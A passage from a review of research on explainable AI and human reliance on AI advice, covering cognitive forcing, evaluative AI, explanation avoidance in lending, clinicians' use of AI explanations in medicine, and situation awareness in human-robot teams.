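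Above all, the examples could expose the AI's mistakes. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both examples. Participants were right in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong about both examples when its prediction for the present case was right. Errors on both examples are strong evidence that the AI is unreliable for cases of this kind, though they don't verify the answer. A simpler display might work as well, such as a note that the AI was wrong about both of the most similar past cases.

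The study was small, and Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the results can't show whether examples were better than predictions alone. Most participants knew a lot about machine learning, which probably helped them see what two wrong examples implied. Chen and colleagues note an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples supported appropriate reliance less than feature attributions did.

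### What would count against each account

The information argument is a proof, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can test the estimates that researchers base on it. They can also test the other three accounts directly.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Explanations help most where people leave useful information unused | Estimates of unused information repeatedly fail to predict which explanations help |
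| Verifiability | Only explanations that make the answer cheaper to check produce complementary performance beyond plain advice | An explanation that offers no such check does so, compared with advice and a confidence score |
| Costs and benefits | Overreliance falls when checking gets cheaper or errors matter more | People still accept wrong answers when the task is hard, the check is easy and the stakes are high |
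| Intuition | People overrule wrong advice when they keep their own view of the case or see signs that the AI is unreliable | Examples work just as well without the true answers that reveal the AI's mistakes |

The random heat maps are some evidence against the first account, since they improved accuracy without adding information. Chen and colleagues' examples come close to contradicting the second account, but contradicting it would require a comparison with plain advice.

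All four accounts can explain why highlights didn't help with the beer reviews, so that result is a poor test of any of them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman think the highlights added too little to what people already knew. Fok and Weld's explanation is that the highlights didn't let anyone check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy to judge without help, and Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the highlights may have interfered with people's own reading.

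Testing longer reviews would help show whether the problem was effort or verifiability. If it was effort, highlights should start to reduce overreliance once reading the whole text becomes a burden. If it was verifiability, highlights should still fail, because a few phrases can't establish what a long review concludes. A third group could see a sentence in which the reviewer states an overall verdict, which is quick to read and nearly settles the question. In either case, this group should catch more of the AI's mistakes.

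## Getting people to think about the explanation

An explanation can help someone catch an AI's mistake only if they examine it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely do. Evaluating every explanation takes effort, so people form a general view of how competent the AI is and act on that. They then treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues treated checking as a choice that people weigh up. On Buçinca and colleagues' account, people often act out of habit without considering whether to check.

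Several findings fit the hypothesis. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations often made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern among 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites research in which people became overconfident even when the explanations contained no useful information.

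But a careful reader could make the same mistakes if the explanations looked equally good for right and wrong answers, as attribution tables usually do. A better test uses explanations that would reveal the error to anyone who read them closely.

### Forcing people to stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran such a test with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the ingredients it had recognised. Its suggestions were correct for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so an attentive participant could notice that, say, the rice was missing from the list.

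The researchers compared ordinary explanations with cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt habitual judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

| Design | When people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation |
|---|---|
| No AI | Never |
| Explanation | Immediately |
| Uncertainty | Immediately, with a confidence score if the AI was unsure |
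| On demand | After clicking a button |
| Update | After making their own decision, which they could then change |
| Wait | After 30 seconds |

The last three are the forcing designs. They did not differ significantly from one another, and the results below combine them.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
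| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong, even though everyone who saw the AI's advice also had the clue on the screen.

Overall accuracy did not improve. Based on the averages, people with immediate explanations found the right ingredient in about 72% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing designs. The forcing designs seem to have reduced overreliance somewhat but increased underreliance.

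People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences weren't significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might pick the one whose users catch the fewest of the AI's errors.

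The researchers then split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring half, where the change was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, but testing each half separately doesn't establish that the benefits differed. On the easier measure, finding the main source of carbohydrates, the benefit was more even, with increases from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. The high-scoring half trusted the forcing designs less than immediate explanations, while the low-scoring half trusted both equally.

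### Whether people learn from the explanation

Lower overreliance doesn't prove that people read the explanations. In the on-demand design, some may never have clicked the button, and in the update design, some may have kept their first answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used learning as a sign of attention, since someone who thinks about an explanation should remember some of it.

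Their participants decide which of two meals contains more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned. The score for learning is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

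Someone whose accuracy rises from 50% to 70% scores 0.4. If accuracy falls, the formula divides the change by the initial accuracy. Each experiment compared one AI design with two forms of feedback that people received after they answered without AI.

| AI design | Participants | Learning with the AI | With "correct" or "not quite" only | With feedback and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
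| Own decision first, then both | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs helped people answer the immediate question. But only the design that withheld the AI's recommendation taught people more than minimal feedback did, and a replication confirmed this. Deciding first, which had reduced overreliance in the earlier study, taught people no more than minimal feedback did. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may make people think harder about what they already know without making them take in the AI's information.

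An explanation without a recommendation is a kind of partial explanation, because the person has to supply the last step. In this experiment that step was short, since anyone told that avocados are a significant source of fat could look for the meal with avocado. The AI was also always right, so the result doesn't show whether people would reject a bad explanation. This design may also have drawn more attention to the explanation because green arrows pointed to it, while in the other designs they pointed to the recommended answer.

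A system can also phrase its explanation as a question. It could ask the loan officer whether the applicant's debt figure will still be right next month, instead of stating that debt lowered the score. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. People who received questions recognised flawed statements better than those who received ordinary explanations or no help. Here too the AI was always right. If the system were fallible, a question about the wrong feature could distract the officer from the mistake.

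### Explanations that anticipate the user's answer

Even an attentive reader may find that an explanation doesn't address their own reasoning. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts the user's choice and explains why the AI's choice is better. Its explanations answer the "Why P rather than Q?" question from Miller's survey, where P is the AI's choice and Q is the user's predicted choice.

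The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One model scored each exercise by how well it matched the person's fitness, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert. A second model had the same structure but learned its weights from laypeople's choices. The system compared the two models' top exercises feature by feature under the expert's weights and kept only the features on which their scores differed. GPT-4 turned these into prose. For a 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, the explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

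The researchers randomly assigned 628 people to five groups. Everyone answered five questions without AI, then 14 with help, then five more without AI. The figures are accuracy on the final five questions, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

| Help with the 14 questions | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation of the AI's choice | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
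| Contrast with the user's own earlier answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

The gain of eight points over ordinary explanations is statistically significant and equals less than half a question out of five. Decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate. The evidence that anticipating the user's answer caused the gain is weaker, because the predicted contrast beat the random one only marginally. The comparison with no AI is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise only from the groups with AI. This may have left more careless participants in the group without it.

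A contrastive explanation can mislead when the AI is wrong. In this experiment, the alternative was also wrong in those cases, so the explanation supported one wrong answer over another. The method is also less useful to a loan officer choosing only between approval and refusal, because the alternative is obvious.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, asked people for even more effort by letting them rewrite the explanation. Their system presents a neural network's reasoning as if-then rules and retrains the network to follow the user's edits. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. In preliminary interviews, however, most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, so editing could also build a user's misconceptions into the model.

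### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes that for some decisions, the AI should not make recommendations. He imagines two wise friends. Bluster always gives an opinion on the right answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable systems resemble Bluster, and Miller wants more that resemble Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

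The argument rests on two premises. The first is that a recommendation takes control away from the person, who may fixate on it and look only for supporting evidence. The second, drawn from research on experts that Miller cites, is that people use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones and then look for evidence about each. An explanation of a recommendation makes them investigate the machine's reasoning instead of, say, a patient's symptoms or an applicant's finances. Miller is also wary of designs that try to suppress intuition, because an expert's quick judgement is often good.

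The main drawback is the extra work. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The proposal might suit a large business loan but not a queue of routine applications. Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but the audience only imagined a difficult decision and did not have to do the work. People in the meal experiment did have to do it, and they rated the more demanding designs as more complex.

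Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight = ln [probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of borrowers who default have a high debt ratio, compared with 10% of those who repay. A high ratio then has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39 in favour of default. If 20% of defaulters and 50% of repayers have long job tenure, its weight is ln 0.4 = −0.92. For an applicant with both, the weights add up to 0.47 in favour of default, provided the two features are independent. But if only 10% of applicants default, this applicant has an 85% chance of repaying. An officer who sees only the evidence has to remember how rare defaults are, whereas a recommendation could already account for this.

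In experiments, Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this approach than with either a recommendation or an explanation alone. Underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. The explanation-only design also withheld the recommendation, so the gain over it supports Miller's idea that people need evidence on both sides. *Visual Evaluative AI* applies the same method to photographs of skin lesions, giving evidence for and against several diagnoses.

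Withholding the answer may help less with the immediate decision but improve later ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes research on game players who received either a recommended move or a signal to think carefully. The signals improved the immediate move less than recommendations did, but they led to stronger play in the moves that followed.

### Choosing not to see the explanation

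All these designs assume that people would use an explanation if something prompted them to. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people sometimes prefer not to see one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real loans of 10,000 dollars. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants, and that the AI gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI or override it and approve both loans.

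According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others earned one only if the loan was repaid. Those paid for repayment were more likely to want the scores and less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that avoidance of explanations rose by 8.8 percentage points.

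Participants might have skipped the explanation because the scores already gave them what they needed to earn the bonus. To test this, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail (according to the study's registration, whether a phone number was odd or even). The difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared. This supports Chan's interpretation that people avoided learning about discrimination that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable.

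When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% increase, which would mean a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most people still followed the AI after seeing the bias.

A second experiment removed the moral conflict. An AI labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because the label would be misleading if the gap had caused it. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation. They offered 23.7% more only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. A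 loan officer who knows that an applicant's car loan ends next month could make the same mistake. She may feel that she already knows enough, even though she has the most to gain from checking whether debt drove the refusal.

These results are evidence against showing a recommendation while hiding its explanation behind a button. In the meal experiment, the on-demand design hid both the recommendation and the explanation, so people had to think about the meal before they could see the AI's answer. Chan's participants could use the prediction without looking at the explanation. A bank that pays its loan officers based on repayment and offers explanations on request could truthfully call its system explainable, although officers might not read the explanations in the cases where they matter most. In a Harvard Business Review article republished by Infobae, Chan says that explainability cannot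 be left entirely to individual choice when people's incentives favour deliberate blindness.

Showing the explanation automatically would remove the choice of whether to open it, but the meal experiment suggests that many people would still not examine it. A bank looking for evidence of discrimination would do better to send the information to an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on repayment. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a real model's attribution table would be more likely to list proxies such as job tenure. Avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial, so real loan officers might open such a table more readily than Chan's participants did, but they might learn less from it about whether the model is fair.

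## Expert decision-makers: the evidence from medicine

Chan's participants only played loan officers, and most people in the experiments so far were online workers with no training in the task. Trained professionals might use explanations better, because they know what a good reason for the decision looks like. They might also gain less, because they can already see what the explanations point out. The most informative experiments on this question come from medicine, where researchers can recruit clinicians who make such decisions for a living. Even so, *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study with radiologists who read prostate scans, notes that very few studies examine AI assistance in real clinical decisions by experts.

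### A biased model for respiratory failure

When a patient is admitted with acute respiratory failure, the cause may be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely each cause was in nine vignettes. Each vignette described a patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and included a chest X-ray. Some also showed an AI's rating for each disease. According to The Hospitalist, 231 clinicians received only the AI's ratings, and 226 also received explanations, which were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

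Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The table combines results from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and from Healthcare Dive.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy, ratings alone | Change in accuracy, ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
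| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from about 73% without AI to roughly 62%. Adding heat maps raised accuracy by 2.3 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Heat maps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model, which had no planted bias. If clinicians had been using the heat maps to detect the bias, the maps should have helped far more with the biased model than with the standard one.

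In one case described by the University of Michigan, the heat map showed evidence of the model's bias by highlighting features outside the lungs that reflect a patient's age, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Because the heat map showed only the location, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia, realise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Medical training teaches people to read X-rays, but not necessarily to recognise how a neural network goes wrong.

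Even a clinician who worked all this out would at best have got back to her unaided accuracy.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Psychiatrists often have to try several antidepressants before one works. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI advice improved the choice of drug. Its 220 participants, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each participant decided five cases alone and 12 with a simulated AI, whose top recommendation was right in two-thirds of cases.

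Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A participant's score was the rating of the drug they chose. The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with advice alone:

- A placebo said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.
- A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction.
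- A heuristic explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without AI, the average score was 0.357. Correct advice did not raise it significantly, whichever explanation came with it. Wrong advice lowered it, and the lowest score came with the feature-based explanation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that wrong advice lowers scores, because the fall from 0.298 to 0.262 is within the margin of error.

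Participants averaged 0.356 with the AI's help but would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation, so they rejected a lot of good advice. They had little chance to learn how reliable the advice was, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model.

Participants who reported more familiarity with machine learning were less receptive to the AI's recommendations. Those who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. The 5% figure is oddly low, because picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and a knowledgeable psychiatrist who ignored the AI should still have agreed with it more often when it was right. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days, and some may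 have answered without much thought.

### An arrow on an X-ray

In medical imaging, an "explanation" can be an annotation that marks where a finding is, such as an arrow pointing to a collapsed lung, or an account of what led the model to its output. The heat maps in the respiratory failure experiment were meant to be the second kind, which is why they could highlight bones that had nothing to do with pneumonia. An annotation can help a physician even if it doesn't show how the model found the problem.

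Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested annotations on X-rays. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Participants reviewed eight past X-rays with short patient histories. Each X-ray came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, and half also had arrows as annotations. A senior radiologist had written the advice and drawn the arrows, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human radiologist.

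Arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists gained 3.41 points, which was not significant (p = 0.120). These results don't establish that arrows help only non-specialists. The two gains differ by 2.25 points, and a rough calculation from the p-values gives that difference a margin of error of about 7 points. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray the arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

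The advice was always correct and participants answered by saying whether they agreed with it, so accuracy in this experiment meant agreement. The result would have been the same whether the arrows helped physicians see the problem or only made the advice look more authoritative. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would also have followed wrong advice, because physicians in their earlier study with the same X-rays often failed to reject it.

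### Brain scans with right and wrong advice

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which some of the AI's advice was wrong. In three separate sessions, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees checked the same 50 head CT cases for bleeding inside the skull: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations. The Lancet Digital Health published the study in 2026.

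Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. Annotations reduced this underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed, but did not make reading faster.

How far this applies to other systems depends on the AI's accuracy. According to Yesil's (2026) summary of the published version, the advice was right in 80% of cases, so each participant received good advice in 40 cases and bad advice in ten. Someone who rejected 15% of the good advice and accepted 40% of the bad would make six errors from underreliance and four from overreliance, despite handling bad advice much worse than good advice. With a less accurate AI, overreliance could easily become the larger problem.

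Yesil also reports that correct, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For someone who is right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the comparison is with no AI, and it leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong.

Annotations can also produce false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation*, Novak and co-authors (2026) had 30 radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers read 150 past head scans, with and without a commercial tool that marks the abnormalities it detects. With the tool, readers found 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%, but correctly cleared 78.9% of normal scans, down from 84.5%. Two-thirds of the scans were abnormal. If only one in ten were, the same changes would lead to about seven more abnormalities found and about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 scans.

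### What expertise changes

The most direct comparison of experts and lay people concerns skin disease. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), Xu and colleagues gave both groups an AI's prediction with a confidence score, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation. All the explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because lay people judged whether moles were cancerous while clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of conditions.

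Other experiments with specialists also find that most of the benefit comes from the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when the researchers added a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not significant and amounts to a fifth of a scan per surgeon. The study was one of only eight, or 15.7% of those covered, that the review rated at low risk of bias.

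Experts differ from crowd workers more clearly in how readily they take advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, such as heart traces and knee scans. Seeing the AI's opinion after making their own decision raised their accuracy by only two points. Rejecting good advice was more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice. This suggests that designs meant to make people more sceptical, such as cognitive forcing, could do harm in a specialist clinic if the AI is usually right.

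Specialists also differ from one another in how they use an AI. In a 2025 study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days before any explanation was added. But the sonographers varied in how much they trusted and relied on the AI and in how well they performed, so a hospital cannot assume that all its staff would gain as much.

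The form of a written explanation affects specialists' decisions too. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists helped by a large language model diagnosed best when it gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

The main experiments also differ in what they can show about explanations.

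| Experiment | Cases | Included unaided decisions | Compared explained advice with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | Vignettes with X-rays | Yes | Yes |
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | Invented vignettes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | Past X-rays with short histories | No | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues, brain scans | CT scans with patient information | Yes | Yes |
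| Novak, brain scans | Past scans | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues, skin disease | Images | Yes | Yes |
| Neurosurgeons in the systematic review | MRI scans | Yes | Yes |
| Nicolson and colleagues, pregnancy | Ultrasound images | Yes | Yes |

No decision in these studies affected a patient's treatment. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic setting, a simulated intensive care unit. Physicians examined a mannequin and read the patient's data, and a researcher playing a nurse asked them for a prescription. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. The simulation still left out interruptions, legal liability and the chance to order another test or ask a colleague, any of which could change how a physician uses advice.

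### Responsibility and validation

Many people think physicians need to know why an AI recommends a diagnosis, because physicians are responsible for the diagnoses they make. A physician who can't give a reason for a treatment can't justify it to the patient, to a colleague or in court. Malcom and Smith report that US Food and Drug Administration guidance similarly calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning.

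In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods cannot be trusted to explain decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make a system safe. Medicine already works this way with some drugs. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium because trials show that it helps, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

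The respiratory failure experiment supports the argument. Heat maps did not protect clinicians from a model that diagnosed pneumonia based on age, but testing it on patients over 80 without pneumonia would have exposed the flaw before the model reached a hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether its developers studied similar patients, what happens when it is wrong and who is accountable. None of the questions is about explanations of individual outputs.

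Defenders of explanations can reply that validation covers only what the testers think to check. Testers are likely to check whether errors vary with a patient's age, but they may not think to check whether the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. A model can also become less accurate after validation, when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change. These are good reasons to give explanations to the people who test and monitor the system, but weaker reasons to rely on a physician to notice a fault during a consultation, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did poorly at noticing faults.

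A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but developers often validate an AI without a physician using it. The simulated AI for antidepressants was far more accurate than the psychiatrists, yet it did not improve their choices, so validation has to measure the decisions of clinicians who use the system. Ghassemi, also a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, warned HospiMedica in 2026 that AI advice and explanations can both lead people to defer to the AI too readily.

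The two sides may also want reasons for different things. A physician has to justify her diagnosis, which is different from justifying the software's output. If she diagnoses a brain bleed, she can point to the blood on the scan, and an annotation that leads her to it lets her verify the AI's answer, in Fok and Weld's sense. If an AI instead predicts that a patient will deteriorate overnight, she may have nothing comparable to point to. She still has her own examination and the system's record with similar patients, but a heat map would not show her how often such warnings are right.

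## Teams that act together over time

The clinicians in these experiments received advice about one patient, gave a judgement and moved on to the next. In joint work, a person and a machine both act repeatedly, and each action changes what the other should do next. A rescue worker searching a damaged building with a robot needs to know where it is going so that she can search somewhere else. She has to find this out while she is searching, so reading an explanation takes time away from the search.

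### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The concept first drew attention in aviation, as cockpits became more automated and pilots needed help keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) adopt these three levels from Mica Endsley's work and match each with the information an explanation should supply.

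Suppose the rescue robot turns back before it reaches the east corridor, with 30% of its battery left. To continue, it would need 33%: 10% to search the corridor, 18% to return to the exit, and 5% that it must keep in reserve.

| Level | The worker's question | What the explanation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing? | It is heading for the exit and has not searched the east corridor |
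| Comprehension | Why? | It doesn't have enough charge to search the corridor and return with its reserve intact |
| Projection | What will it do next, and what would change that? | It will recharge for 20 minutes and then search the corridor. If she opens a fire door that cuts the trip back to 12%, it will search now |

A worker who knows only that the robot is leaving might assume the corridor is blocked. The third level helps her most because it lets her choose between opening the door and searching the corridor herself.

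But she also has to watch the ceiling and keep track of her colleagues, not just the robot. Sanneman and Shah stress that awareness of the AI is only part of the awareness a person needs, that even full awareness doesn't guarantee good performance, and that irrelevant information can make a team perform worse by adding to the person's workload.

The timing of an explanation therefore matters as much as its content. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report concerned largely with military operations, separates display transparency, a live view of what the system is doing and is about to do, from explainability, which provides the reasons for a past action. The committee expects people under time pressure to decide mainly from the live display, and explanations to improve their mental models for the next occasion. The rescue worker could use a display of the robot's route and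 battery during the search, and learn about the 5% reserve in training or at the debriefing.

Researchers disagree about how much information about an AI to show operators during a task. According to the National Academies, some argue that people's mental models of an AI will become outdated as it keeps learning, so operators will depend more on live displays. Others think operators in demanding situations will be too busy to evaluate the AI and will need the information beforehand or afterwards.

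The two frameworks also use different terms for the same thing. Sanneman and Shah count a statement of what the robot is doing as an explanation, but the National Academies would call it display transparency. Much of the research on "explanations" in teams is about live displays.

Some of that research is encouraging. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), cited by the National Academies, operators accepted or rejected an agent's suggestions for unmanned vehicles. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty raised them by another 2% and 14%, and the operators did not report a higher workload. However, this task is close to the AI-advised decisions of earlier sections, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the person also has to keep working.

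### Measuring what teammates expect of each other

Teammates have a shared mental model when they have the same expectations about who will do what, how they will coordinate and what will result. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs share a mental model if both expect the person in front to turn first. When one teammate is a machine, the person needs an accurate picture of the machine's behaviour, and the machine needs some way to predict the person's.

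Researchers usually test the person's situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask questions with known answers, such as where the robot is, which conditions it responds to and what it will do next. Questions about its next action resemble the simulation tests described earlier, but the person has to answer from memory in the middle of a task. The interruptions are distracting, so the team may not perform as it normally would.

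### Building a house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, avoided this problem by measuring awareness and performance in separate experiments. In both, a person and a software agent worked together in the video game Minecraft to build a four-level house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The agent could gather materials and craft some items, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a chest and could not chat, but the person could always see the agent's view of the game.

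The agent followed two small decision trees that the researchers wrote by hand. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's next action. The researchers compared three displays: one with no information about the trees, a status display with a short phrase giving each tree's current output, and one that showed the trees with the active branches highlighted.

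In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, and the researchers paused the play every two minutes to ask questions. In the second, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house, first alone and then once with each display. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

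| Compared with no explanation | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' perception of the situation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Viewers' understanding of the agent | Better | Better |
| Viewers' prediction of the agent | No significant difference | Better |
| Novices' building time | Faster | No significant difference |
| Experts' building time | Slower (both displays combined) | Slower (both displays combined) |

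The decision tree gave viewers the most awareness, but it did not help novices build faster, and experts did better with no explanation. Experts were also slower when the display showed both trees than when it left out what the agent inferred about the player. Players still rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the agent without explanations, so a team that chose its display by these ratings would have slowed its experts down.

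The evidence for opposite effects on experts and novices comes from small groups that the researchers defined after seeing the data. "Novice" is also relative, since everyone knew the controls. In the second experiment, all three agents behaved identically, although the researchers told players they were different, so someone who had learned the rules from the tree in one round could have used them in a later round without the tree. Randomising the order spread this advantage across the displays, but it probably made the differences between them look smaller.

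### Why awareness can rise while performance falls

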